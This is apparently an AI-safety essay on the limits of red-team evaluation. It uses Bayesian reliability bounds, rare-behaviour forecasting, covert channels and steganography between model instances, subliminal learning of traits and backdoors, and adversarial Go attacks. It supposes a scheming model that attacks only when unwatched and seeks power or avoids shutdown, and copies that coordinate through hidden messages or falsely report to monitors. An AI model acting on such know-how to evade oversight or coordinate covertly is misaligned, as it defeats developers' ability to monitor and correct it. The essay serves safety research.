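A model that thinks of more strategies than the red team has more chances to find one that works. To see how quickly this matters, suppose the red team and the model draw strategies from the same pool, and let *p* be the unknown share of the pool that works. Assume a uniform prior, so that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before any testing.

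1. The chance that *n* strategies all fail is the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, the chance that *n* + *k* strategies all fail is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1).
3. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *k* more strategies fail, given that *n* have already failed. It is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1).
4. The chance that at least one of the *k* succeeds is therefore *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

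After 19 failed strategies, the next one has a 4.8% chance of succeeding, but the next 20 have a 50% chance of including at least one success. To keep that chance below 0.1%, the red team would need about 20,000 failures.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use the version with *k* = 1 to ask how far to trust the next product of a method that has always succeeded. They also give a version for running time. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

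The right value of *k* depends on how well the model can tell which strategies would work. The formula gives the chance that at least one of *k* strategies works, but the model still has to pick it out. If the model gets only one attempt and cannot tell good strategies from bad ones, *k* is effectively 1, however many it thinks of. If it can accurately predict how the safeguards would respond, it can discard the failures in advance, and *k* may be in the hundreds.

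The prior matters even more. A uniform prior means expecting half of all strategies to work before testing any, which few developers would accept. The table compares the uniform prior with two alternatives after 19 failed attacks.

| Belief before testing | 1 more strategy | 20 more | 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success share equally likely | 4.8% | 50% | 98% |
| Success share averages 1% | 0.8% | 14% | 89% |
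| 50% chance that nothing works, otherwise every share equally likely | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.7% |

(In the second row, the prior replaces the 1 in the formula's denominator with 99.) In the third row, further search makes little difference, because the 19 failures have made it about 95% likely that there is nothing to find. Someone who holds that view needs a reason, such as a physical barrier that blocks a whole route to harm.

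Nineteen failed attacks cannot show which row is right. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail. To conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, you more or less have to believe it before you start testing. They add that this belief must have a scientific foundation.

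The calculation also assumes that the strategies are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, we have no reason to expect untested strategies to work better or worse than tested ones. Red teams often violate this assumption by trying their most promising ideas first. This is reassuring, because the strategies they leave untested are probably less likely to work.

Strategies that people find hard to think of may be more likely to succeed than the ones red teams tried, because developers are less likely to have built safeguards against them. Some never occur to people because they are bad strategies, but either way the 19 failed attacks are weak evidence about them.

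Using several red teams only partly solves this. Littlewood and Strigini describe projects in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, hoping that their mistakes would differ. The combined system was more reliable than a single version, but much less reliable than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Some attacks may likewise be hard for any human to think of, so two human red teams that both find nothing give less than twice the reassurance of one.

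### Choosing the moment

A model can exceed an accurately measured average success rate by choosing when to use a known attack. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time on 999 of every 1,000 tasks and 60% of the time on the other one. Its average success rate is about 0.16%. A model that recognises the exceptional task and attacks only on that task succeeds 60% of the time, about 375 times the average.

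A red team that tries the attack on 300 randomly chosen tasks has about a 62% chance of seeing no successes, in which case it would report an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. That bound is correct for the average across tasks, but it is too low by a factor of 60 for a model that can choose which tasks to attack.

The model's judgement need not be perfect. Suppose it always recognises the exceptional task but also mistakes 1% of the ordinary tasks for it. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would pick out about 11. If it attacked one of these at random, it would succeed about 5.6% of the time, which is still around 35 times the average.

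Averages can hide large differences in real data too. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts while varying a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied.

One remedy is to let the red team choose when to attack too, and to report the rate on the worst task. This works if the team can tell which tasks are exceptional. If it can't, it has to test them all, and bounding the rate at 1% for each of 1,000 tasks takes about 300,000 attempts. The test set must also include the exceptional task. It won't if the task is exceptional because nobody is testing, which a model with evaluation awareness might be able to detect.

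### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

Models in wide use answer far more requests than anyone can test, so some failures appear only after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict these failures from small tests.

Their method does not wait for a bad answer to appear. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model would give one, which they call the elicitation probability. A request that seems harmless after one answer may have a probability of one in a thousand. As the number of requests grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way, and this makes a forecast possible:

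1. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. They fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line. To forecast the worst of 10,000 requests, they find the score that only one request in 10,000 should reach.

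In the main experiment, another model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error across all the forecasts was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

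They also studied choices that matter more for scheming. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those developers use to adapt a model to a job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when developers would most need a forecast.

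These results show that a test can reveal something about failures that did not occur during it, which the rule of three alone cannot do. But Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and their simulated deployment from the same source, and the users did not adapt to the model. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones may involve billions of requests. They suggest that longer forecasts would need only a little more extrapolation, but they have not checked this.

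For a scheming model, the main difficulty is the assumption that test and deployment requests come from the same source. The forecast works because bad behaviour has small but measurable probabilities on test requests, and the highest probability rises as more requests are sampled. A model that acts only when it recognises a particular opportunity may have a probability of practically zero on every test request. The line through the ten highest scores would then describe the model's ordinary mistakes and carry no information about that opportunity.

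### Doubt about the list of strategies

Engineers who assess safety-critical software can combine a measured failure rate with doubt about the measurement. In the early 1990s, British experts assessed the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After a review of the whole plant, the regulators accepted one in 1,000, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system.

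At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that if experts were reasonably confident of the stronger claim, they could treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the probability of failure is at most *y*, and will say nothing more. The worst case consistent with that statement puts probability 1 − *x* on a failure rate of exactly *y*, and probability *x* on certain failure. The expected probability of failure is therefore at most

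(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

Let *y* be the red-team estimate and *x* the doubt that this estimate covers the model's best option. If *y* is 0.001 and *x* is 0.05, the bound is about 5.1%. Almost all of this comes from doubt about the list of strategies, so the bound would still be 5% even if the red team's measured rate fell to zero. To lower the bound to 0.1%, developers would need about 99.91% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.01%.

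The bound is conservative in that no prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs can give a worse result, a property that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes for this family of methods. But Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. Its weakness is that it assumes the attack is certain to succeed if the list is incomplete.

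Developers should use a lower success rate for missed strategies if they can justify it. If a missed strategy would succeed at most 10% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.6% instead of 5.1%. The justification would have to come from something that works against any strategy, such as a final barrier that the model cannot influence.

Applying the bound separately to each of many attempts also makes it far too pessimistic. Compounding 5.1% over 100 attempts gives a 99.5% chance of at least one success. But all the attempts share the same uncertainty about whether the list is missing something better, and the worst case for all 100 together is a 14% chance of at least one success. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out more generally that a prior which is conservative for one claim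 may not be for another. They also report earlier findings that small departures from independent trials can greatly affect such results.

In ordinary software, running without failure soon lowers a pessimistic bound on the chance of failure. Bishop and colleagues describe an expert who is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%. Before any testing, the bound is about 5%. After 50 demands without a failure, it is below 0.09%, because a system that was likely to fail would probably have failed by then. This holds only if the demands represent real use and the testers recognise every failure.

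Failed attacks from the red team's list do little to reduce doubt about attacks that aren't on it. A period without incidents after release is not much better evidence if the model may be waiting for an opportunity to attack, since until then it would produce the same record as a harmless model.

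## Information theory of hidden messages

A company may run thousands of instances of a model at once, each working on its own task. A control evaluation that tests one instance at a time assumes instances cannot secretly coordinate. If they can, the red-team estimate may be too optimistic, because several instances can carry out plans that no single one could.

Even a very short message can make a large difference. Suppose an attack works only if two instances act in the same hour, and they have 1,000 hours to choose from. If each picks an hour at random, they have a 0.1% chance of picking the same one. A message from one to the other naming the hour would guarantee a match, and it would need only about 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. Three random letters carry about 14 bits.

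Copies of the same model might manage this without a message, since they may reason alike and both settle on the first hour. They need a message when one has learned something the other doesn't know, for example that an opportunity has come up.

### The prisoners' problem

Research on steganography usually starts from a story that Gustavus Simmons told in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry messages between them, but only if he can read them. The prisoners therefore have to hide their plan inside messages that look innocent. If the prisoners are two instances of a model, the warden is the developer who reads their messages.

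Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that he first thought of hidden channels as a way to cheat systems that check compliance with a nuclear test ban. The host of such a system could decode every message and confirm that it contained only what both sides had agreed. But a message could have more than one valid coded form, and the sender's choice of form could carry extra information. The host would conclude that nothing was hidden in the message, which Simmons points out was technically true.

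The host anticipated hidden messages and had a sound way of checking what each message said, but he missed this channel because he assumed any secret would be in the content. A red team that tests whether inspectors can spot suspicious content could make the same mistake.

### Channels that nobody meant to build

Ten years earlier, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) had considered a related problem, how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. The program could leak data in an obvious way, such as saving it in a file the owner can open, or by misusing something the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. Lampson gave the name "covert channels" to channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the speed of a shared computer.

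Complete isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson considered it impractical. The alternative was to list all the channels and block each one, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list had six entries, which he described as the full range he had been able to think of. He credited the example about the computer's speed to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, so without a colleague's help his list might have lacked a whole kind of channel. (Decades later, leaks through the timing of processors surprised chip designers too.)

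Lampson also suggested the easier option of accepting some leakage but limiting how much information can get through. Restricting the form of the bill, for instance, could reduce that leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits. Such a limit works well against a program trying to steal a large set of records, but less well against model instances trying to coordinate, because 10 bits are enough to specify the hour at which to act.

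### Cachin's definition

An inspector who cannot list every channel might still notice that the messages are unusual. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000; first presented in 1998) offers a way to measure how hard this is. It treats the inspector's task as deciding whether a message came from the ordinary source or from one that hides something.

Let *C*(*x*) be the probability that the ordinary source produces message *x*, and *H*(*x*) the probability that the hiding source does. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between them:

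*D* = sum over all *x* of *C*(*x*) × log₂[*C*(*x*) / *H*(*x*)]

The logarithm measures how strongly message *x* favours the ordinary explanation, and the sum averages this over ordinary messages. If the two sources produce every message with the same probability, *D* is zero and the inspector can do no better than guess. Cachin calls this perfect security. A larger *D* gives the inspector more evidence for telling the two sources apart.

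Some inspectors must never accuse an innocent sender. For them, the definition leads to a simple limit:

1. The inspector sorts every possible message into "pass" or "flag". Ordinary messages always pass, because she never raises a false alarm. Let *m* be the chance that a message with hidden content also passes.
2. The relative entropy between the verdicts on the two sources is 1 × log₂(1/*m*).
3. Sorting messages into two groups cannot make the sources easier to tell apart than the messages themselves do. If the relative entropy of the messages is *e* bits, then log₂(1/*m*) is at most *e*.
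4. Therefore *m* is at least 2^(−*e*).

At a relative entropy of 0.1 bits, the inspector will miss the hidden message at least 93% of the time. Relative entropies add for independent messages, so 50 such messages total 5 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to about 3%.

The inspector may do much worse than this minimum. If she must never raise a false alarm, she can flag only messages that the ordinary source would never produce. Suppose ordinary content is like flips of a fair coin, and content with something hidden is like flips of a coin that lands heads 68% of the time. The relative entropy is then about 0.1 bits per flip, but a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so she can never flag anything, however many flips she sees.

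More messages help an inspector who can accept some false alarms. If she flags every run of 50 flips with at least 32 heads, she will wrongly flag about 3% of ordinary runs and miss about 22% of biased ones. With 200 flips and a threshold of 118 heads, both error rates are below 1%. But a company that checked 10,000 runs of 50 flips a day would get more than 300 false alarms, and its staff might soon stop taking them seriously.

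Cachin's result for repeated messages also assumes that all of them or none of them hide something. If only one message in 50 does, the relative entropy of the whole batch is still at most 0.1 bits, and an inspector who never raises a false alarm will miss the hidden message at least 93% of the time. A red team that uses a channel constantly gives the inspector far more evidence than a model that uses it once, so the inspector's success against the team may be a poor guide to its success against the model.

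### What the prisoners share and the warden lacks

Cachin assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key. Two instances of the same model share all their weights, and therefore the habits and associations learned in training. Some of these habits and associations might serve as a key without anyone arranging it. The developers have the same weights but cannot simply read the associations from them. They could ask another copy of the model to look for hidden messages, but a scheming copy would have a reason to report finding none.

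He also assumes that the inspector knows the probabilities of ordinary content. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that nobody knows these probabilities for the written reasoning of language models. To estimate them, an inspector needs samples with no hidden content, but she cannot choose those samples unless she can already recognise hidden content. Samples from another model are a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies greatly between models. A human red team has the same difficulty, since it cannot tell whether the text it regards as ordinary is free of hidden messages.

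Inspectors tend to look for text that seems odd. Anwar and colleagues point out that this can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal and flag odd text that is a harmless result of training. They cite strange wording from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording meant anything.

Cachin's model allows the prisoners too much freedom in one respect. By his definition, a perfectly encrypted message is secure if ordinary messages are random strings of bits, but he remarks that no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings. Developers can likewise restrict what instances of a model send each other. Short answers from a fixed list leave less room for hidden content than free text, but they also make the instances less useful.

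Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much a message helps its intended recipient compared with a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Suppose the message raises the recipient's score on some task from 50% to 80%, but raises the trusted model's score only from 50% to 60%. The recipient gains 30 percentage points and the trusted model gains 10, so two-thirds of the message's value to the recipient is unavailable to the trusted model. This comparison can reveal a hidden message even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. However, the inspector has to choose a task on which the hidden content helps. For example, a message that specifies an hour would not improve scores on a programming test.

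Anwar and colleagues see early signs that current models can hide messages, though this ability weakens on more complex text. However, the studies they cite as evidence are from 2025 or earlier.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The best evidence that models can pick up information people do not see comes from experiments in which no model was trying to hide anything. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the work, and their account sets out the design:

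1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher produces material unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to it.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on what is left, which means training it further. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
4. They train a control student in the same way on material from a model without the trait.
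5. They ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

In the reproduction, each student trained on 10,000 lists of numbers. When the teacher's assigned favourite was Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But with some favourites, such as elephants, dogs and tigers, students became less likely to name the teacher's choice. Gemma, another open model, showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

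Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's lists from the control lists. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's list about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the lists must differ, because the students trained on them turned out differently. In Cachin's terms, the relative entropy is small but above zero. If each list contributed only 0.001 bits, 10,000 lists would contribute 10 bits, and an inspector might easily detect the difference with the right test, which the classifier evidently was not.

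The effect also occurs with training material other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new kinds of training task tested, though again not for every trait. With summaries of texts, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

### The shared base model as a key

The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student having the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. Feng and colleagues did get weak transfer between different base models.

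Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed push in one direction on the teacher's internal activations. This push slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including lists of numbers. A student trained to imitate the lists acquires a similar push, which makes it favour cats when asked about animals. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The explanation also predicts which traits will pass. For four of the animals they tested, adding the push directly to the model never made it favour the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

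Different models represent cats in different ways, so a push that makes one model favour cats may have no such effect on another. The shared base model therefore works somewhat like Cachin's secret key. Human inspectors lack this key, and so do AI inspectors built on a different base model.

Phantom transfer, a variant of the experiment that uses ordinary written answers instead of numbers, does pass preferences between different models. However, Feng and colleagues report that the answers contain subtle traces of the preference, which people and AI judges can often find by reading closely. If this holds more widely, people may often be able to find the signals that different models can all pick up. The hardest signals to see would then be those between copies of one model, and a scheming model's copies are also the instances most likely to share its aims.

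### What the experiments leave open about coordination

None of this shows that a model can send a message on purpose. The teacher did not choose its numbers to convey anything, and it had little control over what the student learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that students' preference for a similar item often increased more than their preference for the item the teacher favoured. Such a channel is too imprecise for a sender to reliably communicate a particular hour.

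The student also has to be trained on the material. Two instances deployed in a company may read each other's output, but reading does not change their weights, and these experiments give no sign that a model can pick up a trait just by reading the numbers. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that deployed instances could coordinate an attack.

These results are more relevant to the training of new models on text from older ones, which developers do routinely. A trait might spread this way even if the older model never intended it to, and the trait may be more serious than a liking for a particular animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack in a simulated working environment transferred between models, as did a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. It also notes that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. A red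 team that searched such training data for harmful content would probably find nothing wrong with it.

### Why one test can miss the effect

Developers could train a student on the data and see what it learns, but the result would depend on how they trained it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that the trait passed only with add-ons of a suitable size, and not when they trained all of the weights.

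The result also depended on the standing instructions. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in 0.9% when it had different ones, which was lower than before any training.

Feng and colleagues think the conclusion about LoRA was a mistake. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, for LoRA add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each size, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. Training all the weights also passed on the trait once they used 500,000 examples. The correction is convincing on whether the effect needs LoRA, but it does not refute the finding about standing instructions.

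The dispute shows how easily a test of training data could miss a hidden trait. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that loved cats. A student trained by updating all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. A developer who tried only the first method would conclude that the data was harmless, but anyone who later used the second would get a model with the trait.

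## Experiments in games, simulated worlds and mathematics

Games and mathematics are good places to check whether machines find things that experts have missed, because the experts' knowledge is on record and it is usually clear whether a new idea works. Machines have repeatedly found such things, but they have usually had far more practice and feedback than a scheming model could expect.

### A move that people would rarely play

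In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one at the board game Go. AlphaGo had learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Move 37 of the second game became famous because it went against conventional teaching. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated that a player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

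That figure describes how people play, not how good the move was. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes the move as pivotal, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about move 37* reports that KataGo, a later Go program, rates it as leaving the odds of winning unchanged. Humans also find rare moves. Google DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win.

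The probabilities of unlikely moves can also add up. If 200 of the moves available on a Go board each had a one in 10,000 chance of being played, a player would choose one of them about 2% of the time. Similarly, even if each odd idea is unlikely to occur to a model, a red team may be wrong to ignore all of them.

### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

A more demanding test is whether a machine can find a strategy that experts have missed and that wins reliably. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried this against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it:

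1. The opponent started with a random neural network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position, but had no access to the weights.
2. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version of KataGo to play.

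The first opponent won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 games.

Another opponent, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a completely different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

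The second opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo, even though KataGo searched enough before each move to be much stronger than the best humans. With about 2,400 times as much search, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The opponent that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. A single rating is misleading when results form a cycle like this. KataGo, the superhuman program, was the defender in this experiment, whereas in a control evaluation the AI is the attacker. The result shows that an attacker that is weak in general can still beat a much stronger defender if it has searched for that defender's weaknesses.

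Wang and colleagues also programmed several simple attacks by hand. None worked well against the patched KataGo, so someone who tested it only with these attacks would have badly underestimated its weakness. The attacks were meant as baselines, and a determined human effort might have done better. But to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had exploited either weakness in the years KataGo was widely used.

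### Understanding a strategy after seeing it

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the trained opponent's games. Without help from a computer, they won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. They also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people later beat several other Go programs the same way.

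Strong players had not anticipated the ring attack, but they could understand it once they saw it. A red team needs to find a strategy before the model uses it, so understanding it later does not make the estimate any more accurate. That ability does make AI tools more useful, because a team that can see why a suggested attack works can test it, vary it and look for similar ones. The ring attack is an example of weak cognitive uncontainability, in which people don't think of a strategy themselves but can understand it when they see it.

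Some chess knowledge seems to be similar. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes concepts extracted from the program that appeared to go beyond what people knew. Four top grandmasters were shown positions illustrating these concepts and improved at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that people can grasp this knowledge. Results from four people are enough to show that experts can learn some of it, but not how much. The study also cannot show whether people could learn concepts that the method failed to extract.

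### How far defences helped in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the ring attack. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun adding examples of the attack to the program's training in December 2022. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

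| Defence | Games won by known attackers | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% |
| Different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

(The defending programs did different amounts of search in these tests, so the figures are not exactly comparable.)

The second row resembles an optimistic red-team estimate. Testing the final defender against the attackers from earlier rounds would have shown it losing a few per cent of its games. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81%. That attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender examined eight times as many positions. But the attacker from the last of the nine rounds still won 42% of its games against a defender that searched far more than that.

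Most of the new attackers used variations on the ring, and safeguards against one variation did not stop the others here. People see little difference between the variations and can easily teach a beginner to defend against them, but the programs learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

One attacker did find a new kind of weakness. It set up positions where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. It won 91% of its games, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

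The rule against early passing held up better than any of these defences. Wang and colleagues checked that the opponent they trained against the patched KataGo never won by the passing trick. Training KataGo to recognise an attack gave no such protection against newly trained attackers. This is some evidence for safeguards that remove an option altogether, although the attacker found another way to win.

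Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, and suggest that other training methods could also help.

### Surprises in simulated worlds

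Simulated worlds with objects and physics leave more room for unexpected behaviour than Go, which has a short list of legal moves. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes AI agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a space with boxes and ramps. The researchers gave them no direct reward for using these objects. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The seekers later learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter.

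A person could have predicted the shelters and ramps by thinking about real boxes. Riding a box is harder to foresee because the simulation allows it but real physics does not. Computer systems can also behave differently than their designers intended, and a red team that reasons from the intended design may miss what the system permits.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many such stories from researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly copying and varying the most successful ones. In some stories, the programs exposed bugs the researchers didn't know about, or met a goal in a way that defeated its purpose.

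The collection is fact-checked, but it cannot show how often such things happen, because its stories were chosen for being surprising. Ordinary scientific papers have the opposite bias, because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the new results.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

AI companies have announced many mathematical discoveries in 2026, but announcements, like anecdotes, are selective. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoided this problem by choosing the problems in advance and reporting every result.

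Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website of problems associated with Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human guidance.

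This test measures invention in current models better than Go does, because the models are general-purpose systems rather than programs trained on a single game. Mathematicians had studied many of the problems for decades, so solving one of those means finding something that experts had looked for and missed. Because the list of problems was fixed, the results also give a success rate.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none, but they may still be able to solve such problems. If the 68 were a random sample of similar problems, then by the rule of three, a model that solved none could still have a success rate of up to about 4.4%, which is higher than Astra's 2.9%.

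The score also depends on effort. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more problems, and the total cost rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. It proved two of the three in only one of three attempts each. If the chance of success is one in three, a single attempt will usually fail, so asking a model once for its best idea can underestimate what it can find. But more effort did not always help. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none.

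One of the proofs shows how simple a missed idea can be. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is about networks of points joined by lines. A tree is a connected network with no loops. The conjecture says that a network with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every possible tree with *k* points, for any *k* up to *n*. For example, any network with 10 points and more than 10 lines contains every tree with 4 points. Astra's proof works by counting:

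1. There are *n*! ways to put the points in order. For each order, count the lines that join the first point to a later one. If the network has *m* lines, the total over all orders is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.
2. For any tree with *k* points, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! + *C*, where *C* counts certain cases in which a copy of the tree appears. This step takes a further argument.
3. If the network contains no copy of the tree, *C* is zero. Then 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!, so *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

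A network with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades without finding this proof. Another of Astra's solutions contradicted what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected, and people may search less thoroughly for an answer they think is wrong.

Bloom thinks the hardest of the five solutions, however, will take people some time to understand properly. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a solution to an open problem may contain no significant new idea, since a small change to known methods is sometimes enough. That matters when judging a model's originality, but a red team could also fail to anticipate an attack that makes only a small change to a known one.

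The results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a 6 October release by OpenAI, which used a model it had not made public. A developer may therefore have a more inventive model than any that outside testers can examine.

That release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%. This figure is much less informative than Epoch AI's, because OpenAI has not published the failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), some mathematicians suspect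 that the model also came up with some of the questions, in which case it may have chosen ones that suited it. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

### Practice and feedback

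Success in these settings depended on conditions that a scheming model would often lack. The Go attackers had exact rules, a clear result after every game and an opponent that never changed, and they could lose as many games as they needed to. The hide-and-seek agents needed about 100 million rounds to learn to use ramps. A model trying to get past unfamiliar safeguards might have only one attempt.

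Wang and colleagues' results suggest that practice against the specific target matters. Their attacking program had learned to exploit KataGo. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Both had the same weakness as KataGo, since people later beat them with the ring attack, but the attacking program still used KataGo's network to predict their replies.

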